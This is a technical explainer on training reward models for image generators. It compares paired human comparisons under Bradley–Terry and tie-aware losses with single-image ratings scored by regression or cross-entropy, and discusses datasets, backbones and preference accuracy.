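# Training reward models for image generation on paired comparisons and on single rated images

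## Reward models for image generation and the human feedback they learn from

A reward model for image generation is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image and returns a number meant to match human judgement of how good the image is for that prompt. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it in place of human annotators, because a single training run may produce a hundred thousand or more images, too many for people to judge. The human judgements come in two main forms. Annotators can compare two images made from the same prompt and pick the better one, which gives paired data, or they can judge one image at a time with a rating or a pass/fail label, which gives unpaired data. Both forms can train the same network, but they carry different information, and developers of recent image generators differ in which they use.

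### Why a generator's own training is not enough

A text-to-image model, or image generator, makes a picture from a written description, the prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. During training, the software takes an existing image x₀, mixes it with random noise ε in some proportion t, and feeds the network the noisy result x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε together with the prompt c. The network v_θ must predict the direction that leads from the image to the noise, and training reduces the average squared error of that prediction:

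‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions backwards, step by step, until an image appears.

This denoising objective does not directly capture what people care about, such as composition, texture or faithfulness to the prompt, as Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own generator in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. A sixth finger may change few pixels and add little to the squared error, but a viewer notices it immediately. The training data is also a problem, because the images vary in quality and their captions differ from what users type. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators check images from the generators of that time, and on average about 21 percent showed distorted, missing or duplicated body parts.

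Resemblance to real images is a poor guide to which generated images people prefer. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) ranked nine generators by FID and by the choices of human judges. The two rankings correlated at −0.90, meaning that people tended to prefer images from the models with worse FID. Part of the cause is the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. High values worsen FID but produce images people like more. The test used only 100 captions. FID is not the training loss, but both measure how closely generated images resemble the data.

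### What developers do with the score

A reward model gives image x a score r(x, c) for prompt c. The simplest use of this score is best-of-n selection, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, define as generating n images for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest r(x, c). This leaves the generator unchanged but requires n generations for every image delivered. In the ImageReward study, Xu and colleagues used their model to select from 9, 25 or 64 candidates, and annotators preferred the selected images to randomly chosen ones 77.1 percent of the time on average.

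Predicted scores can also be used to filter training data. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) used them to select images for fine-tuning Muse, and the fine-tuned model produced better images than the original. None of the images in their labelled set came from Muse.

The most demanding use is reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring images more likely. The algorithm usually maximises the average of r(x, c) minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores a group of images for one prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu and colleagues report a gain of 78 points in Elo rating, a number that summarises wins and losses in head-to-head votes. Ban,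 Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, gained 69 points on the open model FLUX.2-dev by combining a reward model trained on about 5 million votes with checklists of yes/no questions about each image. They needed the checklists because, when they trained the generator on the preference score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. This is called reward hacking, which means that the generator raises its score in ways that people do not find better.

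### Four ways to label four images

Suppose a generator has made four images from the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". Image A is correct and well lit. Image B is correct but dull. Image C is the most attractive of the four, but the door is green. In image D, the front wheel merges into the pavement.

In a comparison, the annotator sees two images side by side and picks the better one. Some datasets also allow a tie, for when the annotator finds neither image better. Before settling on a design for their web application, Kirstain and colleagues tried showing four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last version gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. After each choice, the application replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user compares again.

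A full ranking orders all four images, for instance A, B, C, D, and so supplies 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 paired comparisons. The ImageReward annotators ranked between four and nine images per prompt, which makes 6 to 36 pairs, less any ties. A single pick gives less information than a ranking, because picking A shows that A beats B, C and D but not how those three compare with each other. Users of the image service Midjourney receive four images and choose one, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turned such choices into pairs.

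To rate images, the annotator gives each one a number on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5. A might get 5, B and C 4, and D 1. These ratings lose the order of B and C, which the ranking recorded, but they show that D is far behind the rest. The ranking would be the same if D were nearly as good as C. Liang and colleagues had three people rate every image and averaged their numbers, which breaks many ties like the one between B and C.

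A pass/fail label, or binary label, records only whether an image meets a rule. If the rule is "matches the prompt and has no visible faults", A and B pass while C and D fail. If the rule concerns faults alone, C passes too. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used a safety rule, which all four bicycles would pass. Two annotators marked each of its images as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third settled disagreements.

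Comparisons, rankings and single picks are all paired data, because each can be reduced to statements that one image is better than another for the same prompt. Ratings and binary labels are unpaired data. A dataset can contain both kinds. For example, the ImageReward annotators rated every image from 1 to 7 before ranking the images, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings.

### The main public datasets

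| Dataset | Form of label | Size | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Paired: rankings of 4–9 images, with 1–7 ratings alongside | 136,892 pairs, 8,878 prompts | Generated | Xu and colleagues |
| Pick-a-Pic | Paired: choice between two, ties allowed | 583,747 training pairs, 37,523 prompts | Generated | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPDv3 | Paired: choice between two by 9–19 annotators, plus Midjourney users' picks | 1.17 million pairs, 1.08 million images | Mostly generated, about 58,000 real | Ma and colleagues |
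| RichHF-18K | Unpaired: four ratings from 1 to 5, plus marked flaws and misrendered words | About 18,000 images | Generated | Liang and colleagues |
| UnsafeBench | Unpaired: safe or unsafe | 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images | About half generated, half real | Qu and colleagues |

Pick-a-Pic has grown since its paper appeared; *FestDPO* (2026) puts the second version at 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts.

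The paired datasets are far larger than the rated ones. Comparisons are often a by-product of people using a service, as with the Midjourney picks or the votes that Ban and colleagues collected, whereas ratings usually need hired annotators and a written scale. The number of pairs somewhat overstates a dataset's size, since one image can appear in many pairs. According to Ma and colleagues, the 137,000 pairs in ImageRewardDB draw on about 50,000 images. Unlike the other four, UnsafeBench was built to test safety classifiers, and its labels describe the image without regard to any prompt. RichHF-18K takes its images from Pick-a-Pic, so people have both compared and rated images from that collection.

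### Labels, loss and use

The research literature uses "pointwise" and "pairwise" to describe the labels, the loss (the quantity that training reduces), or the finished model. The Bradley–Terry loss is pairwise and pushes the preferred image's score above the other's, while a regression loss is pointwise and pulls each image's score towards its human rating. Once trained, a pointwise scorer rates each image on its own, while a pairwise judge takes two images together and picks the better one.

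A reward model can be trained on comparisons and still score one image at a time. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues trained two reward models from the same kind of network, one on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and one on ratings with regression. They call the first approach "pairwise" and the second "pointwise", although both finished models score a single image. Su and colleagues would call both models pointwise, because they name a model by how it is used.

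Most models trained on pairs are pointwise scorers, including ImageReward, Kirstain and colleagues' PickScore, and HPSv3. This works because the loss assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of r(A, c) − r(B, c). The network computes each score separately before the subtraction, so after training a developer can use the score on its own. Su and colleagues point out that this step assumes preference depends only on each image's own quality, not on anything that arises from seeing the two together.

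A pairwise judge avoids that assumption, and it can write out its reasoning about the differences before or after its verdict. In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one model of each kind for judging posters. They recommend the pairwise one for tasks such as filtering data rather than for reinforcement learning, which would require too many comparisons. Ban and colleagues, for example, generate 24 images per prompt during training. Scoring them takes 24 evaluations with a pointwise model, but comparing every pair takes 276. Another difficulty, reported in *Think Before You Score* (2026), is that pairwise verdicts often change when the two images swap places, especially with smaller models. Lai and colleagues found that even large commercial models favour whichever image comes first, so they ran every comparison twice.

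Su and colleagues prompted UnifiedReward-Think, a model trained only to compare two images, to rate one image at a time. Its ratings put 53.6 percent of the ImageRewardDB test pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50 percent. CLIP, a general image-and-text network with no training on preferences, reached 57.1 percent, and their own pointwise scorer, also trained on pairs, reached 66.3 percent. The two trained models differ in other ways as well, since UnifiedReward-Think can give only coarse ratings in words, but both learned from pairs, so paired labels alone can't explain its low score.

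### Inside a reward model

Almost every reward model combines a large pretrained network, called the backbone, which already handles images and text, with a small output head that turns the backbone's internal representation into a number. Developers then fine-tune some or all of the model on the human labels.

In 2023, reward models for image generation were usually built on CLIP or BLIP. CLIP encodes the prompt and the image separately as lists of numbers and measures how well they match. PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP that uses this measure as its score, so it needs no extra layers to produce one. ImageReward uses BLIP, which processes the text and image together, and adds a small multilayer network on top to produce the score. During training, ImageReward froze 70 percent of BLIP's layers to keep the model from memorising the training set.

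Since about 2025, most new reward models have started from a vision-language model (VLM), a pretrained network that reads images and text and can answer questions about them. HPSv3 adds a small network to the VLM Qwen2-VL. Ban and colleagues add a single linear layer to a VLM with 27 billion parameters. The reward model for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL uses the VLM's own vocabulary to produce a score. The VLM assigns a probability to each of the answers 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the answers weighted by those probabilities, so 60 percent on "4" and 40 percent on "5" gives 4.4. *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes an exception that starts from the image generator itself.

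A backbone's size seems to matter at least as much as its type. Ma and colleagues trained three backbones under the same conditions and tested them on HPDv3. CLIP ordered 63.5 percent of pairs correctly, a 2-billion-parameter VLM 66.3 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter VLM 76.9 percent. On the ImageRewardDB test set, the smaller VLM did worse than CLIP.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at judging an image's content. Su and colleagues trained a small VLM on ImageRewardDB and raised its accuracy on human preferences from 55.3 to 66.3 percent, but its accuracy on tests of counting, position and composition fell from 85.4 to 78.4 percent. They attribute the drop to the training pairs. Two images of one prompt usually differ in style and finish as well as in content, so a network can often identify the preferred one without relying on what the picture shows. Adding pairs with the same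 image but different captions brought accuracy on the content tests back to 85.3 percent.

### Preference accuracy

The percentages above are preference accuracies, meaning the share of held-out human comparisons (those not used in training) that a reward model orders correctly. A pointwise scorer rates each image separately, and it orders a pair correctly when the image that people preferred gets the higher score.

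To account for ties, Kirstain and colleagues give a model one point for matching the human label and half a point when either the label or the prediction, but not both, is a tie. Random guessing scores 56.8 percent under this rule instead of 50. PickScore reached 70.5 percent and human experts 68.0 percent, which the paper calls superhuman performance. However, the experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind when writing the prompt.

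A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the test set. HPSv3 scores 66.8 percent on ImageRewardDB, 72.8 on Pick-a-Pic, 76.9 on HPDv3 and 85.4 on the older HPDv2. Accuracy on ImageRewardDB has risen only slightly, from 65.1 percent for ImageReward in 2023 to 66.3 for the 2026 model of Su and colleagues, probably partly because people disagree with one another. In a separate check, the ImageReward researchers agreed with one another on only 71.2 percent of pairs.

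The measure also ignores the score gap, the difference between the two images' scores, so a narrow success counts as much as a wide one. It also compares images only within a prompt. Liang and colleagues tested how well PickScore's scores correlated with human ratings of overall quality across different prompts, using images from the same collection that had supplied its training pairs. The correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.58 for their own model. Their model had the advantage of training on ratings gathered in the same way as the test ratings, while PickScore's training didn't require its scores to be comparable across prompts.

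## Learning a score from paired comparisons

Most reward models trained on comparisons use a formula that turns the scores of two images into the chance that a person picks the first over the second. Training adjusts the network until the formula fits the choices people made. An early version of this idea came from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people compare two things through a noisy impression of each. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that reward models use today. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces that version back at least to a 1929 paper by Zermelo.

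### From a choice to a loss

Bradley and Terry gave each competitor a positive strength γ and set the chance that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

A competitor with twice its opponent's strength therefore wins two times in three. For images, the strength is the exponential of the score, γ = e^r, which is positive whatever the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

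P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same. The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, and each extra point of gap multiplies the odds in favour of A by e, or about 2.7.

To fit the network, developers look for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise. For a prompt c with preferred image x_w and rejected image x_l, the loss is

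L = −log σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. The loss has barely changed as reward models have grown. Xu and colleagues used it for ImageReward in 2023, and in 2026 Ban and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry objective on votes covering more than 100 image generators.

### One training step

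Suppose an annotator preferred image A to image B, and the network currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives this choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31, so the gradient is −0.31 for A's score and +0.31 for B's. Training moves against the gradient, which raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. If we could change the scores directly, a step of a tenth of the gradient would bring them to 1.231 and 0.369 and reduce the loss to 0.35. Had the annotator picked B, the loss would have been 1.17 and the derivative 0.69. Choices that contradict the current scores therefore change the network more than choices that agree with them.

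In practice, the two scores can't be adjusted independently, because the same weights produce both. The software passes the gradients back through the network and updates the weights using the average gradient over a batch of pairs. The batch size was 64 pairs for ImageReward, 128 for PickScore and 1,024 for Ban and colleagues' model.

Suppose the reward model's last layer computes r = w·h + b, where h is the backbone's list of numbers for the prompt and image, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The gradient on w is −0.31 × (h_A − h_B), so any number in h that is the same for both images cancels out. The constant b receives −0.31 from one image and +0.31 from the other, which sum to zero, so b keeps its initial value however many pairs the developers collect.

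### No zero point and no common scale across prompts

The fate of b is one case of a more general gap in the loss. Add any amount k(c) to the scores of all images for prompt c, and the difference is

(r(x_w, c) + k(c)) − (r(x_l, c) + k(c)) = r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)

Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probability, the loss and the gradient unchanged. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the annotator's choice as well as 1.2 and 0.4 do. A reward model is therefore "not an absolute measurement device", as *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it. A score of 1.2 doesn't show whether an image is good or bad, and a score of zero doesn't separate good images from bad ones.

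Because k(c) can differ from prompt to prompt, the labels also do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. Hunter restates Ford's 1957 observation that if competitors fall into two groups that never meet, the results give no basis for rating a member of one group against a member of the other. Images made from different prompts form such groups when every pair shares a prompt. In classical uses of the model, statisticians remove the freedom to choose this constant by convention, for instance by making all strengths sum to one, but this only sets the scale within a group whose members have been compared with each other.

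A neural network scores all prompts with the same weights, so the offsets for different prompts are not set independently. Its scores may be partly comparable across prompts, but that comparability comes from pretraining and from the way the network generalises. Su and colleagues showed how uneven it is by testing whether an image scored higher with a correct caption than with an incorrect one. The offset does not cancel in this test because the two scores belong to different prompts. When the wrong caption contained an extra object or attribute, ImageReward was right 96.1 percent of the time. When the captions differed in where an object was, ImageReward was right 52.0 percent of the time and PickScore 50.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Possible causes are the free offset and the stylistic shortcuts described earlier. The extra training pairs that Su and colleagues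 added help with both, since each pair keeps the image fixed and ties the scores of two prompts together.

The offset cancels out when a reward model compares images made from the same prompt, as in best-of-n selection, and in GRPO, which subtracts the average score of a group made from one prompt. It also cancels out when developers compare generators by their average scores on the same prompts. Xu and colleagues compared six generators this way, and ImageReward ranked them in the same order as human judges did, while the ranking from CLIP scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the human one. The offset does affect the results when developers filter a mixed collection with a single cut-off, because the best image for a prompt can fail, or the worst can pass, due to that prompt's offset.

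### Score gaps without a limit

Besides the offset, the loss leaves open how far apart the scores are. When many people judge the same pair, the gap between the two scores depends on how much they disagree. If 69 of 100 people prefer image A to image B, and A scores d higher than B, the average loss is −0.69 log σ(d) − 0.31 log σ(−d), which is lowest at d = 0.8. A wider gap would raise the loss on the 31 dissenting votes by more than it would lower the loss on the other 69.

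When a pair has only one vote, widening the score gap in favor of the chosen image always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.37 at a gap of 0.8, 0.13 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. It never reaches zero, and the gradient shrinks but never changes direction. Ford noticed the same problem in 1957. If one group of competitors wins every match against another, making the winners stronger always improves the fit, so no best set of strengths exists.

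Conflicting choices elsewhere in the data partly limit how wide the score gaps become. A pair that the network orders wrongly by 8 points has a loss of about 8, so wide gaps are risky while the network still makes mistakes. But a large network can memorise its training pairs, and once it orders all of them correctly, doubling every score lowers the loss on every pair. Preference accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so it won't show that the gaps are widening.

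One common defence is to stop training early. Ban and colleagues trained for a single pass over their votes. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, a total of 512,000 pairs, which is less than one pass over their training set. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs every 100 steps and kept the most accurate version. Developers can also rescale the scores after training. Before using their preference score to train a generator, Ban and colleagues subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation within each batch. This corrects a uniform stretching of the scale, but not the uneven stretching that occurs when the scores in easy pairs drift much further apart than those in hard pairs.

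Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) address uneven stretching for video in *Reward Lightning*. Their training data mixed 30,000 pairs of videos from a single generator, which are hard to tell apart, with easier pairs, including 12,000 that each match a real video with a generated one. They report that the loss kept widening the gaps on the easy pairs, which the network achieved by learning superficial signs of generated video, and that the network then became less sensitive to the small differences that decide the hard pairs. To prevent this, they track the average gap μ on the hard pairs during training and replace the gap d on every easy pair with the smaller of d and μ. Once an easy pair's gap exceeds μ, its gradient is zero and the pair stops influencing the weights.

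### Rankings and the training of ImageReward

The loss is computed on pairs, so developers who collect rankings have to convert them into pairs. The ImageReward annotators sorted the four to nine images for each prompt into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. Two images in the same slot count as a tie, and every other combination becomes a training pair. With nine images, four of the five slots must hold two images each, so a ranking yields at most 32 pairs. Xu and colleagues obtained 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, about 15 per prompt.

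Splitting is simple, but it treats the pairs as independent when they are not. If A is ranked above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no new judgement. One misplaced image can also spoil several pairs at once, up to eight in a ranking of nine. A model known as Plackett–Luce, which Hunter covers as an extension of Bradley–Terry, avoids the split by treating a ranking as a series of picks. The probability of the order A, B, C is

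P(A, B, C) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C))

The first factor is the chance of picking A from all three, and the second is the chance of picking B from the two that remain. A single pick from a set uses only the first factor. Plackett–Luce also has the weakness described above, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

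Xu and colleagues chose the split, following earlier work on language models. The network quickly fitted the training pairs and then overfitted, so they froze most of its layers. The result also depended heavily on the learning rate and batch size. They tested ImageReward on 6,399 pairs from 466 prompts, labeled by annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers. Its preference accuracy was 65.1 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for CLIP and 57.8 percent for BLIP, the network it started from. On a second test set with eight images per prompt, ImageReward ranked the best image first 39.6 percent of the time, and CLIP did so 27.2 percent of the time.

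These were strong results in 2023. ImageReward is now mainly of historical interest as a scorer, but many later projects have kept its recipe.

### PickScore's variant

Kirstain and colleagues wrote the loss in a form that also accepts ties. The first step converts PickScore's scores for the two images into probabilities:

p̂_1 = e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2)), p̂_2 = 1 − p̂_1

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The label is also a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the user preferred the first image, (0, 1) if the user preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between label and prediction, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

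L = p_1 log(p_1 / p̂_1) + p_2 log(p_2 / p̂_2)

For a clear preference, the loss reduces to −log σ(s_w − s_l), as before. For a tie, the loss is zero when the scores are equal and grows as they separate. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, a tie gives a loss of 0.08 and a gradient of 0.19 on each score, which pulls the scores together.

Some users made many comparisons for one prompt. To stop those prompts from dominating, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each pair in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs in the dataset. They also tried a version closer to CLIP's original training, in which the preferred image had to score higher than both the image it was paired with and the images from every other pair in the batch. They expected this to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little loss of performance, but accuracy on Pick-a-Pic dropped from 70.5 to 65.2 percent. Even this version does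 not determine the offset, since it scores all those images against the same prompt.

PickScore and ImageReward each do better on their own data. ImageReward reached 61.1 percent accuracy on Pick-a-Pic, about 4 points above guessing. PickScore reached 61.6 percent on ImageRewardDB, about 12 points above guessing, in tests by Su and colleagues. Kirstain and colleagues list several possible reasons for PickScore's lead on Pick-a-Pic, including a larger dataset, a different backbone and the difference between real users and hired annotators, but did not separate their effects. When PickScore chose one image from 100 candidates for the same prompt, human judges preferred its choice to CLIP's 71.3 percent of the time.

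### A model with room for ties

Labelling a tie as half a win for each side pulls the scores together, but the formula still gives no probability that a person will call a tie. Rao and Kupper added one in 1967. As Hunter explains their model, a judge estimates the gap between two competitors with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is smaller than a threshold, log θ, in either direction. With θ greater than 1, the probabilities are

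P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ e^(r_B))

P(B wins) = e^(r_B) / (θ e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

The first line equals σ(r_A − r_B − log θ), which is the Bradley–Terry curve shifted right by log θ. A's score must exceed B's by log θ for A to win half the time. If θ is 1, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used this model with θ = 5 to train VideoReward, a reward model for generated video. In their printed formula for a win by A, the two scores in the denominator are the wrong way round. That version would never let A's chance of winning exceed one in five, however good A was. The formulas above follow Rao and Kupper's model as Hunter gives it. With θ = 5 they produce these percentages:

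| Score gap (A minus B) | Plain Bradley–Terry: A wins | Tie model: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 69.0 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 37.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 91.6 | 8.0 | 0.4 |

When the scores are equal, the probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The loss is again the negative log probability of the annotator's choice. At a gap of 0.8, a win for A gives a gradient of 0.69 on each score, compared with 0.31 in the model without ties, so clear preferences push the scores apart more strongly. A tie at the same gap gives a gradient of 0.23 in the opposite direction. The gap can still grow without limit under the tie model, because the loss on a clear win keeps falling as the gap widens. Cheng and colleagues encountered this problem with this model.

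Liu and colleagues compared the two losses on their own data, in which annotators had marked each pair of videos as a win for A, a win for B or a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. The plain Bradley–Terry model handled clear preferences well but gave many tied pairs sizeable score gaps. The tie model kept the gaps near zero for tied pairs and wide for clear wins.

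The effect on accuracy was less uniform. To count ties, Liu and colleagues treated every gap between scores below some threshold as a tie and picked the threshold that gave the best result. On their benchmark of recent video generators, the tie model raised accuracy with ties from 52.3 to 60.5 percent for visual quality and from 59.4 to 64.6 percent for motion quality. For motion, the plain model barely beat random scores, which reached 59.1 percent. The gain was only half a point for match to the prompt and 0.3 points for overall preference. When ties were excluded, the two models were about equally accurate. The tie model therefore seems most useful where a developer needs to know that two outputs are equally good, and it does little to help pick the winner of a clear pair. Liu and colleagues also used the same dataset to compare both losses with regression on ratings, which a later section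 covers.

Davidson proposed an alternative to Rao and Kupper's formula in 1970, with the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie in the ratio e^(r_A) : e^(r_B) : θ√(e^(r_A) e^(r_B)). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which applies both models to language models, points out that allowing ties changes the odds of A winning rather than B in Rao and Kupper's model but not in Davidson's. At a gap of 0.8 and θ = 5, those odds rise from 2.2 to 3.7 in Rao and Kupper's model.

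### When one number per image is not enough

All these models make the strong assumption that a single number per image explains every choice people make. If A beats B 69 percent of the time and B beats C 69 percent of the time, the two score gaps of 0.8 add up to 1.6, so A must beat C 83 percent of the time. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, note that both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models assume a hidden overall ranking of this kind.

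A person's choices might not follow a single score. Among the bicycle images described earlier, a person could prefer A to B for its lighting, B to C because C's door is the wrong colour, and C to A because C is more attractive. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The score differences around the cycle must sum to zero, so if all three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives every image the same score and each choice a probability of 50 percent.

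Compressing several qualities into one score causes practical problems even without cycles. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) argues that such a score is hard to interpret and easy to exploit, because a generator can raise it by changing brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt. Ban and colleagues partly guard against this by randomly varying these three properties in their training images.

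The general preference model drops the assumption. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, developed it for language models, giving each answer a list of numbers in place of a single score. In the simplest case the list has two entries, v = (a, b), and the score gap becomes

s(i over j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j, with P(i preferred to j) = σ(s)

Swapping i and j flips the sign of s, so the two probabilities sum to one. If b is 1 for every answer, s is a_i − a_j and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If both entries vary, preferences can form cycles. For example, if images A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, s is the sine of the angle from the first image in a pair to the second. This is 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each image beats the next 70 percent of the time. With longer lists, s is a sum of terms from several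 such circles, which Zhang and colleagues weight according to the prompt.

A pairwise judge can also represent cycles, but it has to process every pair. The general preference model processes each item once, as a pointwise scorer does, and then combines the resulting lists of numbers with simple arithmetic. On a test set built from cyclic preferences between texts, Zhang and colleagues found that its predictions were almost perfect, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. It also beat the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a general benchmark for language reward models. However, it doesn't produce the single score that best-of-n selection and most reinforcement learning rely on. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to train a language model directly on such comparisons.

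It is unclear whether image preferences contain enough cycles to matter. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue for dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption in image generation, citing rock-paper-scissors and studies of human decisions. They used a method based on general preferences to train two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion on Pick-a-Pic, and the method outperformed existing ones that learn from preferences. The method also has the generator compete against its own earlier versions, so the gain alone is not evidence of cycles.

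The best-known datasets can hardly show whether people's preferences form cycles. Xu and colleagues split rankings into pairs, and the pairs from one ranking can never form a cycle because the ranking already puts the images in order. The Pick-a-Pic application replaces each rejected image, so a user never compares all three possible pairs of any three images. Finding cycles would require asking the same people about every pair in a set, one pair at a time.

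## Learning a score from single rated images

A rating or a pass/fail label gives the network a target for a single image, so the loss can compare the network's score with that target directly. This sets the score's zero point and scale, which paired comparisons do not determine. It also makes the score depend on how people use the rating scale.

### Squared error on a rating

For an image x, a prompt c and a human rating y, the loss is the squared difference between score and rating:

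L = (r(x, c) − y)²

Xu and colleagues give this loss for the reward models used to train Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. If the network gives an image a score of 3.2 and the rating is 4, the loss is (3.2 − 4)² = 0.64 and its derivative is 2 × (3.2 − 4) = −1.6, so training raises the score. The gradient is zero at 4, and training would lower a score of 4.8. The scores therefore can't keep spreading apart as they can under the Bradley–Terry loss.

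When several people rate the same image, squared error is lowest when the model predicts their average rating. Ratings of 4, 4 and 4 therefore give the same target as ratings of 5, 5 and 2, even though one person disliked the second image. Squared error also treats all steps on the scale as equal. Scoring a 1 as a 2 adds the same loss as scoring a 4 as a 5, even if the raters thought of those steps as different sizes.

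### Cross-entropy on a pass/fail label

For binary labels, let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The logistic function turns the score into the probability of a pass, and the loss is the negative log probability of the label:

L = −y log σ(r) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(r))

A score of 0.8 means a 69 percent chance of passing. The loss is 0.37 if the label is a pass and 1.17 if it is a fail. These numbers match the earlier example of a comparison with a score gap of 0.8, because cross-entropy is the Bradley–Terry loss with the second image's score fixed at zero. Each label is treated as the result of a comparison with an imaginary borderline image, which the rated image wins if it passes and loses if it fails.

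Cross-entropy shares one weakness of the Bradley–Terry loss. If an image has a single label, pushing its score further in the right direction always lowers the loss. Squared error also works on binary labels, with 1 and 0 as the targets, and the loss is then lowest when the score equals its target. Squared error also penalizes confident mistakes less. If the network gives a failed image a 99 percent chance of passing, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6.

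### Reading a score from a VLM's answers

The reward models for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL need no new output layer, because Xu and colleagues average the VLM's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

R(x, c) = Σ s · p(s | x, c), summed over s = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

Suppose a person rated an image 4 and the VLM gives the probabilities in this table. The last column shows the gradient of the squared error with respect to each digit's logit, the network's raw output before conversion to probabilities. This gradient is 2(R − y) × p(s) × (s − R).

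| Digit | Probability | Contribution to the score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.80 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The contributions add up to a score of 3.63, and the loss is (3.63 − 4)² = 0.14. Training moves against the gradient, so 4 and 5 become more likely and the lower digits less likely. It pushes 5 up more strongly than 4, even though the person answered 4, because the loss depends only on the average. A VLM that split its probability evenly between 3 and 5 would have a loss of zero.

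The alternative is to train the VLM on the answer with cross-entropy and compute the average only after training. The loss in the example is then −log 0.45 = 0.80, and training raises only the probability of 4. Q-Align, a VLM for judging image quality, is trained this way, with the words "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" in place of digits. *Q-SiT* (2025) uses the same five words, on the grounds that VLMs, like people, tend to describe quality in words before numbers.

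Using words as labels requires an extra step, because the average of several people's ratings is rarely a whole number. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), which covers generated images and videos, divides the range from 1 to 5 into five equal intervals and assigns a word to each. Averages of 3.5 and 4.2 both become "good", while 4.3 becomes "excellent". *Next Token Is Enough* (2025) points out that such a scale is hard to refine because no common word lies between "poor" and "bad".

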